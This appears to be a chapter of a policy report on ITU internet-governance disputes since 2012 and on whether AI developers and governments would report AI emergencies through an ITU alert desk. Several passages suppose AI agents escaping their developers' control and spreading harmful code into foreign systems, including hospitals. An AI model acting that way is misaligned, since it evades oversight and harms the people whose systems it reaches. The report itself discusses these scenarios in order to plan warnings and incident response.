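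The internet had developed under bodies other than the ITU. ICANN, a non-profit in California, coordinates domain names and numerical addresses. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which anyone can join, writes many of the protocols that computers use to exchange data. Supporters call this the multistakeholder model, because companies, engineers, civil society and governments all take part. But in 2012 ICANN still did its central job under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, so other governments could fairly complain that the United States had more say than they did.

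### What some members wanted in the treaty

The most ambitious proposal came from a group that included Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It would have given Member States equal rights to manage the internet, including the assignment of names and addresses. The proposal leaked during the conference, and its sponsors withdrew it a few days later.

Europe's large telephone companies instead wanted whoever sends traffic to pay the network that delivers it, so that a video service such as YouTube would have to pay a phone company in Spain or Kenya to reach its customers. European governments didn't take this up, but some African and Arab governments liked it because their income from international calls was falling.

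The United States and Canada wanted delegates to agree at the start that the treaty covered traditional telecommunication operators and not internet companies. Domestic politics left the American delegation little room to compromise. During the first week of the conference, the House of Representatives voted 397 to 0 for a resolution against UN control of the internet.

### The show of nameplates

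Touré, who was still the ITU's Secretary-General, had said that the conference would work by consensus and was not about the internet. As a compromise, the internet text went into a separate, non-binding resolution.

In the early hours of 13 December, the chairman, Mohamed Nasser Al-Ghanim of the UAE's telecommunications regulator, asked delegations to raise their nameplates so that he could get "the feel of the room" on the resolution. He judged that most were in favour, and the resolution stood. When Spain's delegate asked whether that had been a vote, Al-Ghanim said it had not.

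African countries wanted the preamble to recognise a right of access to telecommunication services for Member States, and countries under American sanctions had an obvious interest in such a right. Western delegations replied that human rights, which the preamble also covered, belong to people, not states. Iran called for a formal vote that evening, and the text passed by 77 to 33, with eight abstentions. Terry Kramer, who led the American delegation, then announced that the United States could not sign the treaty. Britain, Canada and others soon took the same position.

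### Did the text threaten the open internet?

| Part of the outcome | Key wording | What worried opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | "the right of access of Member States to international telecommunication services" | It creates a right for states, which a government could use to contest sanctions |
| Article 1 | The rules "do not address the content-related aspects of telecommunications" | Nothing in itself, but some doubted that it was a strong enough safeguard |
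| Article 6 | States shall "endeavour to ensure the security and robustness of international telecommunication networks" | A government could call surveillance or censorship "security" |
| Article 7 | States should try to prevent "unsolicited bulk electronic communications" | To recognise spam, somebody may have to inspect messages |
| Internet resolution | "all governments should have an equal role and responsibility for international Internet governance" | It gives the ITU a way into internet policy |

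None of this gave the ITU control over anything on the internet. A duty to "endeavour" is about the weakest a treaty can impose. A government that wants to censor doesn't need Article 6, because Article 34 of the ITU Constitution already lets a country cut off private communications that appear dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. That power dates back to nineteenth-century telegraph treaties, and Western governments had accepted it many times. The sentence about an equal role for governments came from the 2005 World Summit on the Information Society, where the United States had accepted it.

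The objections make more sense as predictions about what the treaty could lead to. ITU staff had been expanding their cybersecurity work since 2007, and Article 6 would have given them a binding text to cite for it. A later conference could have strengthened the wording. The treaty also defined the companies it covers loosely enough to start arguments about whether internet providers were included. The leaked proposal had shown how much further some members wanted to go, and the ITU had issued its disputed warning about Flame only six months earlier.

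The procedure probably damaged trust as much as the text did. Delegations that expected consensus lost one decision on a count of raised nameplates and another in a formal vote. Their governments have good reason to wonder what the majority will impose on them next time.

### The signatories' case

Democracies were divided over the 2012 treaty. Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, South Africa and Indonesia signed it, along with Russia, China and Iran, while India and Kenya did not. Some of the 55 countries that did not sign only wanted time to consult their capitals.

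Developing countries had a serious complaint about ICANN and the IETF. Both are formally open to everybody, but taking part requires travel money, fluent English and engineers with time to spare, and a small ministry may have none of these. At the ITU, Togo and the United States have one vote each. The 2005 summit had also promised governments "enhanced cooperation" on internet policy, and many of them thought nothing had come of it. The new treaty also contained practical provisions on clear prices for mobile roaming, connections for landlocked countries and access for disabled people. A reasonable delegate could have thought these worth having and the two vague articles harmless.

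Six months after Dubai, documents that Edward Snowden took from the National Security Agency showed that it collected internet communications on an enormous scale, partly through American companies. This weakened the American position because it cast doubt on the claim that the existing arrangements were neutral, though it was not evidence that the ITU would have been a better guardian of the internet.

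The US government let its ICANN contract expire in 2016. Alexander, who managed the handover as a government official, argues that it "defanged" the charge of American control. She is judging her own work, but ICANN has since joined the ITU's development sector as a Sector Member, which suggests that the two organisations no longer treat each other as rivals.

The complaint about exclusion has continued since the contract ended. In a statement annexed to the ITU report, the Russian-led RCC argues that some countries write technology treaties in regional blocs closed to everyone else, while abandoning similar work at the ITU. It says this leaves out most developing countries. The RCC has an interest in speaking for them, since Russia has few allies among rich countries, but it didn't invent their demand. Ghana sent the expert group a paper supporting a revision of the treaty, and Kenya, South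 Africa and Tanzania contributed evidence on its use.

### The Zhao years

Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer who had joined the ITU in the 1980s, succeeded Touré and served as Secretary-General from 2015 to 2022. During those years, Western suspicion shifted from treaty conferences to technical standards, and from Russia towards China.

Critics could point to some of Zhao's own actions. He promoted cooperation with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. In April 2019, when the United States was urging its allies to keep Huawei out of their mobile networks, he told reporters that there was so far no proof to support the security concerns and that Huawei should be free to bid. The remark was defensible, since little evidence was public at the time, but it put the head of a UN agency on one side of a dispute between two of its largest members.

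The "New IP" proposal, which Huawei, two Chinese phone companies and a Chinese ministry brought to the ITU's standards sector in September 2019, caused the most alarm. The Internet Protocol (IP) is the basic set of rules for addressing data and passing it between networks, and it does not guarantee when data will arrive. Huawei's engineers argued that holographic calls and remote surgery would need guaranteed timing, and that satellites and tiny sensors would need addresses of different lengths. They wanted the ITU to start designing a new system from the top down.

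The IETF answered that engineers could extend the existing protocols to meet such needs and that a second system would duplicate work and might not connect to the first. Others had a political objection. New IP was meant to build security into the network, including checks on where data came from, and in March 2020 the Financial Times reported that it could include a command to cut off an address. Engineers could legitimately use such a command to help stop a flood of hostile traffic, and it might even help against the harmful code in the test case, but a government could also use it against a newspaper.

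New IP never became an ITU standard. By the end of 2020, its backers had failed to get the study groups to agree to start the work. The episode gave Western governments reason both to worry about the ITU and to be reassured. A large member could bring a plan to redesign the internet to a UN agency while a Chinese Secretary-General was in office, but the plan failed because the study groups normally decide by consensus.

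### An American against a Russian

In June 2021 Russia and China issued a joint statement calling for a larger ITU role in internet governance and for more of their representatives in its governing bodies. Russia then nominated Rashid Ismailov, a former deputy communications minister who had also worked for Huawei, to succeed Zhao. He ran against Bogdan-Martin, who had spent most of her career at the ITU and ran its development bureau.

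Commentators presented the election as a choice between two kinds of internet. Bogdan-Martin won in Bucharest on 29 September 2022 by 139 votes to 25. It is hard to tell how much of that margin reflected views on internet governance, because Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier. Russia also lost its seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board, for the first time.

Disputes over the internet continued in committee at the same conference. According to USCIB, a lobby group for American companies that do business abroad, US negotiators resisted larger changes to the resolution on networks that use the Internet Protocol. USCIB's members had wanted companies admitted to the Council's working group on internet policy, but governments kept it closed to Sector Members. USCIB also says it is "wary" of ITU work on AI, fearing that a poorly defined programme could stifle innovation.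 It supported a resolution limited to AI that makes telecommunications more efficient, which is close to what Resolution 214 became. The ITU's AI mandate is therefore narrow partly because of the same caution about internet policy.

### A decade of reviewing the treaty

The 2012 treaty took effect in 2015, but countries that joined it still apply the 1988 version in their dealings with countries that didn't. Some ITU members see no practical problem with this, while others say it damages the treaty and the ITU's image.

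Since 2016 the Council has set up three successive expert groups to work out what to do about the treaty. The groups held 16 meetings in total, under chairs from Mexico, Zambia and Egypt. The last group couldn't even agree on whether its instructions allowed it to go through the treaty provision by provision.

The members also disagreed about whether the ITRs were used in practice. European countries surveyed their operators and found none that used them. The RCC's survey found operators that cite them in contracts, and some governments showed that they had built the treaty into national law. Both surveys may well be accurate, because a European operator can rely on commercial contracts and EU law, while one in Tajikistan may have more use for a treaty.

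The ITU report lists four options: stop the discussions because there is no consensus, suspend them until there is one, set up another expert group, or hold a new world conference to revise or abolish the treaty. The expert group agreed on none of them. RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of the last meeting. It calls the options "recommendations" and leaves out the first, stopping the discussions. Belarus, Tajikistan and two large Russian operators, Rostelecom and MegaFon, were among those that submitted papers on revising the treaty and holding a new conference.

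The RCC's legal argument for going ahead is that countries that don't care about the treaty shouldn't be able to stop others from improving it, and could keep the 1988 version if they liked. It suggests holding the conference in 2028, at the invitation of whichever country hosts that year's standards assembly. The argument is respectable, since two versions of the treaty already exist side by side. But a third would make the treaty even less uniform, and supporters of revision say a single set of rules is one of their main aims.

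### The renewed fight in Doha

The dispute reached PP-26 through Resolution 146, which governs the review. In June 2026, the Council of the EU had decided not to support a new conference or "a substantive revision" of the treaty, and said it preferred to implement existing agreements. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reported that a group of African countries filed an amendment to the resolution on 7 November, two days before PP-26 opened. Some other proposals would have reopened treaty negotiations, and some would have ended the review.

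The treaty was only one reason for the distrust. CircleID's *ITU Receives New IPv6 and Internet Governance Proposals Ahead of November Conference* describes competing regional amendments on internet governance, domain names in non-Latin scripts, and IPv6, the newer format for internet addresses. Members also submitted texts on the security of the domain name system and on who pays when networks exchange traffic. Much of this had already come up in Dubai.

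The outcome of these proposals is not yet public, and CircleID reports that the ITU's closing announcement doesn't mention it. PP-26 probably didn't call a new treaty conference, because that would have been a major decision with a date and a budget, and Gibson lists nothing like it among the agreed priorities. A fourth expert group seems more likely, since members have already settled on that compromise three times.

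The meeting at least avoided another open split. Twenty-one of the countries that attended didn't sign the Final Acts, but this is weak evidence of a dispute because delegations sometimes leave early or lack the papers that authorise them to sign. There is no evidence that a bloc refused to sign, as one did in 2012.

### How much of the distrust is left?

Alexander wrote during the conference that "overt battles over Internet governance appear to be fading", and she believes the United States has prevailed overall. The election results seem to support her. Bogdan-Martin easily won a second term, and the heads of the three bureaux come from France, Japan and Estonia. According to the Russian trade publication ComNews, Russia failed to win back either of the seats it lost in 2022 and must wait until 2030 for another chance.

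Bogdan-Martin won a second term with 164 of 173 votes, but she ran unopposed, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Zhao also ran unopposed in 2018 and won 176 of 178 votes, when Washington was deeply suspicious of China's influence in the ITU. An uncontested election shows that governments accept a candidate, but not how far they would trust the ITU with something new.

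The contested races were at least partly about regions and individuals. Nele Leosk of Estonia beat the sitting development director, Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe. Three candidates stood for Deputy Secretary-General, and ComNews reported that two rounds of voting on 12 November produced no winner. Adel Darwish of Bahrain eventually won. Alexander describes the results as leaving "democratic nations in control" of the leadership, but Bahrain is a monarchy whose king holds most of the power.

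The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF and campaigns for the multistakeholder model, is much more worried. Its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), published three months before the Doha conference, warned that a new treaty conference could revive "the divisive 2012 split outcome" and open the way to treaty rules on matters that technical bodies handle better. The paper also opposed "alternative network models" that would centralise control over routing and addressing in the ITU, the same fear that New IP raised. It also opposed payments by those who send traffic, which European operators had proposed in 2012.

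The Internet Society has its own interests, since a larger ITU role would partly reduce the role of the bodies the society supports. As a campaigning group, it also has reason to stress threats before a conference. But it knows the proposals in detail, and Alexander's optimism doesn't contradict most of what it says. Officials can keep disputing the wording of proposals after public disputes fade. The DNS Research Federation, which studies the internet's naming system, saw this at the ITU's standards assembly in 2024. It thought the result was surprisingly good for supporters of the open internet, but said they had to push back against several proposals to get it. It also warned that the assembly left the ITU well placed to write standards for emerging technologies, which could duplicate work elsewhere.

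The dispute over the ITU's role in internet governance also matters less than it did. In 2025 the UN General Assembly reaffirmed the multistakeholder model and made the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting open to governments, companies and civil society, a permanent body. Governments that want to discuss internet policy at the UN therefore have a permanent place to do it outside the ITU.

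Western governments now seem to distrust the ITU's involvement in certain subjects more than they distrust its leaders. They are comfortable with those leaders and with the ITU's work on radio spectrum, satellites and connecting poor countries, but they still resist most attempts to widen its mandate, even with an American in charge. The United States backed Bogdan-Martin for a second term and, at the same conference, tried to bar the ITU from supporting AI governance.

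Governments outside the West could also start to distrust the ITU if they come to see it as an American and European organisation. Alexander notes that African countries have no place in the new leadership, although they have been among the keenest to revise the treaty. Governments that distrust the ITU may doubt its warnings about a Chinese model, or suspect it of being too lenient with a Californian one.

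### What this means for an alert service

An AI alert service should stay well away from the ITRs. Some members already want a revised treaty to cover AI and cybersecurity, and Hill's statement in the annex to the ITU report gives an example. He suggests that countries try to make AI in the international telecommunication network transparent, hold its builders accountable for what it produces, and keep it from having full autonomous control of critical systems. His replacement for Article 6, far longer than the original, would require countries to help companies recover from cyberattacks, encourage people to report vulnerabilities and share the remedies, and refrain from attacking one another's emergency response teams.

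Several of those duties would be useful to an alert desk, and some repeat voluntary norms that UN members have already endorsed. But Hill also proposes that governments promote an international body to identify who was behind a cyberattack, and that they limit their own offensive operations. Putting an alert system in the same treaty would tie a modest service to arguments that members have failed to settle since 2012. A resolution or a Council-approved trial would avoid most of those arguments.

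An alert that asks network operators to block a list of addresses looks much more like the censorship Western delegations feared in Dubai than one that names a component and explains how to delete it, even if the addresses belong to a runaway agent. A government could add an opposition website to the list and say that the UN had told it to block the site. If the desk sends addresses at all, it should present them as technical evidence, with an expiry time, and leave any blocking to national law.

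The dispute over Article 7 is also a reason to limit what the alerts cover. Governments couldn't agree on a rule about junk email, because some thought it would lead to inspecting what people write. They would have the same trouble with alerts about AI-generated propaganda or a chatbot's political answers. An alert service limited to harmful code, stolen models and dangerous agents would sometimes miss a harmful propaganda campaign, but it would be harder to use for censorship.

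Supporters of an alert service shouldn't try to outvote the United States and its allies. When the majority adopted a new treaty in 2012, telephone calls still crossed borders because the 1988 treaty continued to apply. No older arrangement exists for AI alerts. If the United States stayed out, the desk would have contacts in a hundred or more countries but no reliable way to hear from the government that oversees OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

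## Would the main AI powers and developers report through the ITU now?

Neither the United States nor China seems likely to let its developers warn the ITU before telling their own government, and the ITU would probably never hear of some emergencies in either country. A developer whose agent has spread harmful code abroad is the most likely to contact the ITU, because it needs foreign help to remove the code. The best evidence of how developers handle more sensitive matters is from December 2026, when two American companies disclosed weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

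### The United States

The Trump administration has explicitly rejected international oversight of AI. Common Dreams (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, told a summit in New Delhi in February that "we totally reject global governance of AI". President Trump took a similar position at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, according to AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) reported that he called international control a "globalist scheme".

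The American reasons for voting against the UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2, bear more directly on the ITU. According to AP, US diplomat Lauren Lovelace said the US would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. That description could easily cover the ITU, since China sits on its Council. Lovelace also complained that the selection of the panel's members, which the ITU had helped with, was "non-transparent".

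Yet the same administration backed the ITU's American head for a second term. In September 2026 it also announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. These positions are consistent if Washington objects to rules made by other countries but is willing to exchange warnings with a government it has chosen. It might therefore accept an ITU desk that only relayed messages, though the desk's job would have to be narrow, because the US tried to bar the ITU from supporting AI governance.

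The channel with China is a serious alternative to an ITU desk. It links the two governments that oversee most frontier developers, and either can use it without risking a leak from 192 other countries. But it works only if both governments answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The channel also doesn't reach other countries, so in the test case a message to Beijing would not help a hospital in Nairobi.

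### China

China is much more supportive of international bodies. It voted for the UN panel, which has two Chinese members, and asked for only modest changes in its joint proposal on Resolution 214. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. In an action plan published at the same time, China called for countries to share information about AI safety threats and develop emergency responses to them. That is closer to an alert function than anything the United States has endorsed at the UN.

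The proposal shows that China accepts the general idea, but China may prefer to put an alert desk in the new organisation it wants in Shanghai rather than at the ITU. The United States would be very unlikely to report to a desk there.

China's domestic rules are better evidence of what its companies would do. Since September 2021, a company that learns of a security flaw in its own network product has had two days to report it to the industry ministry. The rules also forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations, other than the product's maker. Later that year, engineers at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a software component used worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it hadn't promptly reported the flaw to them.

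Alibaba had done roughly what a good alert system would require. A Chinese laboratory that remembers this would be reluctant to report an unfixed flaw to the ITU, whatever Chinese diplomats say about cooperation. It might feel safer reporting an AI agent that had already escaped, since the rules were written for flaws in products.

### The EU and the Paris Call

The EU's position is harder to interpret. In its instructions for PP-26, the Council of the EU supported the ITU's role, "within its mandate", in working with other UN agencies on the benefits of trustworthy AI, and gave the AI for Good summits as an example. It also asked the ITU to avoid duplicating other organisations' work. The Council neither proposed nor ruled out an incident channel. It welcomed "all efforts" to make telecommunication networks more resilient through awareness raising, technical assistance and training, which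 could perhaps include a relay for warnings.

The European Commission's AI Office could also forward the urgent parts of the incident reports it receives from developers to an ITU desk. It would have to protect the companies' secrets, and some reports would already be days old.

Some European governments have turned to a smaller group. On 9 November 2026, the day PP-26 opened, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that month that the signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The text sets no deadlines, so a signatory could send an alert a month after an incident and still claim to have kept its promise.

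Even so, the Paris Call is the closest OpenAI and Anthropic have come to publicly promising to warn anyone beyond their own government. Its first test came about three weeks later.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In a joint statement posted by Anthropic on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so no software update can repair them. The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods that was designed to resist quantum computers and doesn't have these weaknesses.

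The companies told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". Everyone else found out in stages.

| When | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Before December; the companies withhold the dates | US government | The weaknesses, from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| By 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | The discovery, from its US partner through classified channels |
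| By 3 December | Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites | Enough to call it urgent, but no details it could share |
| 2 December | The public | AI companies had found problems in some cryptography now in use |
| 3 December | The public | Britain considered the discovery new and valid |
| 5 December | The public | Anthropic and OpenAI had made separate discoveries, and the post-quantum standards were unaffected |

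The US government may have known about these weaknesses for some time. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites sources who said that Anthropic had held back its cryptography research since October and Google had nearly stopped its own in November, both at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). The October pause suggests that the agency had heard something by then, though not necessarily about these weaknesses.

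The first public warnings, on 2 December, were confusing. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to switch "immediately", but it and two other agencies said in the joint statement on the NSA website that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both could be true, since a spy agency might exploit a weakness that criminals can't. But two days earlier Anthropic had published unrelated research on the post-quantum methods, and many people confused the two. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, quote an unnamed American official telling people they needn't hoard food.

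The next day, Britain's agency cleared up part of the confusion by confirming that the new encryption threat was separate from Anthropic's research. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not identify the affected methods and said that questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA". Australian agencies had also urged a faster switch by then, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Britain and Australia both belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada and New Zealand.

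EU governments fared worse. The Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az, citing Politico, reported on 4 December that they were worried about not getting full information from the United States, and that their officials had to reassure the public without much reliable information. Some of them may have been briefed privately, but none seems to have said so publicly. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, did say publicly that his company had been briefed, in a post that *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces.

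It is unclear whether the companies broke their Paris promise. They could argue that a discovery in a laboratory isn't an "incident", and they may have told France privately. Either way, there is no public sign that the Paris Call led to an earlier warning for its members.

### What an ITU channel would have added

By the official account, this wasn't an AI emergency. Britain kept its existing timetable, under which the most important systems should switch by the end of 2030, so no country needed an urgent call. An ITU alert would have added little information, because anyone with an internet connection could read the American warning.

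It could have improved the timing and the wording. On the morning of 2 December, every national team could have received the same four points: researchers have found weaknesses in some current methods, the post-quantum standards are unaffected, criminals are unlikely to be able to exploit the weaknesses soon, and operators should replace the old methods, starting with their most sensitive systems. The companies told the public the second point only on Saturday. Officials in Lisbon or Nairobi could have briefed their ministers and perhaps had a contact for questions.

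The ITU also has a technical interest in the subject because it publishes X.509, the standard format for the digital certificates that let a browser check a website's identity. The format works with many kinds of cryptography, so the discovery doesn't break it, but the people who maintain certificates will have to carry out much of the switch. Study Group 17, which looks after the standard, could help poorer countries plan this work over the next few years.

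### What it would have endangered

A full report to the ITU would have been reckless. Many of its members intercept foreign communications, and some store encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. By naming the affected methods and describing the attack, the report would have given their spies a starting point for their own attacks.

Even a short warning can reveal something about the threat behind it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators to find and remove several unapproved cryptographic methods, including some that websites commonly use. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which methods the guidance flagged and inferred that the secret might be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, a common form of encryption, without a quantum computer. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects this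 and similar guesses. They may be wrong, but an expert could infer this much from a public document meant to contain only protective advice.

Early notice could also have been worth a lot of money. If 194 governments had known a day ahead, some official would surely have been tempted to bet against bitcoin. The desk should therefore send such warnings to everyone at the moment of publication, or at most an hour before.

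The ITU might not have received the report anyway. Britain learned of the discovery through classified channels, and intelligence partners usually can't pass on a secret without the sender's consent. According to Geo News, the NSA is also considering requiring security clearances and a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery by AI. It isn't clear whether these requirements would become binding. If they did, an American company that reported to the ITU first could be in serious trouble at home.

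OpenAI doesn't seem to mind. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when", though he called encryption a special case. He may well be right that encryption is special, since Anthropic published its own account of the Claude break-ins. The secrecy around cryptography therefore doesn't show that American companies would hide an escaped agent.

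### Why developers and governments hold back

The simplest reason is money. If investors reacted this strongly to a vague warning about mathematics, a developer could expect serious damage to its own business from an alert that linked its agent to failing hospitals. Its lawyers would worry too, because a report sent at 9 p.m. on Friday is proof of what the company knew by then. They would probably advise waiting until the facts were clearer. That is sound legal advice, but the delay would be terrible for the hospitals.

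Governments may also delay a warning so that their intelligence agencies can use a flaw first. The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for weighing that advantage against public safety. Soghoian considers it biased towards secrecy. He is a long-standing critic of surveillance, but his suspicion is reasonable because the NSA both spies and runs the secretariat for the process.

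Companies don't always tell their own government first about security flaws, which helps explain why governments want reporting rules. In 2017 researchers at Google and elsewhere privately warned Intel about Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that affected most modern processors. Intel told some of its customers, reportedly including Lenovo and Alibaba, but not the US government's computer emergency response team, which learned of the flaws when the news leaked in January 2018. This angered members of Congress, and US officials who remember it will not want to learn about the next flaw through the ITU.

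Another fear is that somebody will exploit the warning. This is well founded for a mathematical weakness, because a rival who learns that one exists knows the search is worthwhile. But Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses independently, and a source in Geo News cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. A Chinese laboratory might need longer to find the same weakness, or might already have it. Either way, keeping other countries ignorant offers a few months' protection at best.

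These motives are much stronger in some emergencies than in others. The table gives a rough judgement of what a developer would do today if the ITU had a staffed desk.

| Emergency | Whom the developer would tell first | Would it tell the ITU? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful code in a public repository | The repository's operator and its national team | Probably, because it needs help in many countries |
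| An agent out of its control in foreign systems | Its government and perhaps the victims | Perhaps, once the victims know |
| Stolen model weights | Its government and the police | Not for days, if at all |
| A dangerous capability found in testing | Its government or a national AI institute | Very unlikely |
| A weakness in cryptography | An intelligence agency | No |

The test case is in the first row, where the developer has little to gain from staying silent because the code is already on other people's computers and any victim may find it. It therefore makes the ITU look better than a fair sample of emergencies would.

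### Rules that developers might accept

An ITU desk could work with these motives if it asked for very little. The developer could send full details only to its national authority and give the desk a short notice with the protective steps and a telephone number. For harmful code, the two messages should go out together, and the home government should get the brief chance described earlier to correct errors, but no veto. For cryptography and dangerous capabilities, the home government would decide whether the desk was told anything. That is a large concession, but the government would make the decision anyway, and a desk that claimed otherwise would lose the reports it could realistically get.

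Confidentiality rules would help ease lawyers' concerns about reporting. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA, the space agency, has run since 1976. NASA has no power to punish them and removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days. The ITU has the same advantage of having no power to punish developers. Removing names would work less well, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and most people could guess which one had reported. Governments could protect developers better by agreeing that nobody may use the first notice as evidence of fault, while leaving courts free to use all other evidence.

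Governments would also have to make the call legal. Export controls provide a precedent, because they once threatened to catch security researchers who sent details of an attack abroad. In 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, about forty countries that coordinate such controls, exempted vulnerability disclosure and the response to cyber incidents from the rules on technology for intrusion software. The United States is a member, but China isn't. An American rule on cryptography research could contain a similar exemption for protective advice, and China could add one to its 2021 rules.

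Limiting warnings to protective steps is the most useful restriction, but it doesn't fully protect the secret, as Valsorda's inference suggests. The desk could hide the affected method in a longer list of old methods to replace. This would make the flaw harder to guess but give a small ministry in Vanuatu a lot of unnecessary work. In the test case, the warning has to name the component, because nobody can delete it without knowing its name.

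None of this would make a government report an incident if it were determined to keep quiet. The desk would then need to hear from the countries where the developer sells its products. India and the EU already collect some incident reports, and Australia plans to. If such governments agreed to forward the protective steps to the ITU, a company could keep an incident secret only by hiding it from regulators in those countries too. This may be a more promising source of reports than any agreement the United States or China would sign.

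### Who hears last

The best reply to this pessimism is that the alternatives are worse for most of the world. The American line to Beijing serves two countries, the Five Eyes serve five, and the Paris Call serves six. A country outside these groups finds out only when the news becomes public. That seems to have happened to much of the EU in December, even though its members are rich, well connected and mostly allied to the United States. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European officials and researchers fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge whether their own systems are secure, and Bolivia and Kenya are in an even weaker position.

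The argument is right about fairness, and it is also practical, because harmful code that survives on computers in countries that heard late can spread back to the countries that heard first. Rushed repairs can also do harm. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will replace their cryptography without enough testing and bring down important systems. Poorer countries have fewer engineers, so they would probably make more of these mistakes.

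But an ITU desk might not hear any earlier than Bolivia does. If the members of the small groups told it nothing, it could send Bolivia only what was already public, such as an NSA press release. There is also a decent case for telling a few countries first when only they can fix the problem, as long as the head start is short. A hospital in Nairobi doesn't need to know how an attack works, and it would be safer if fewer people knew.

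A time limit is therefore the realistic demand. Clubs could keep their technical details private, but once a member told its own hospitals or ministries what to do, it would send the same instructions to the ITU desk for everyone else. If that rule had existed in December, the desk would have received the NSA's advice to American network operators no later than the operators did. The United States would have revealed no secrets by sending it, because the NSA published the advice the same day.

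Some governments would still refuse, if only because they don't want the ITU involved in AI. France and Canada would find it harder to refuse because they have just promised to share alerts. They could start by copying the desk on any alert they send under the Paris Call, which wouldn't require American permission.
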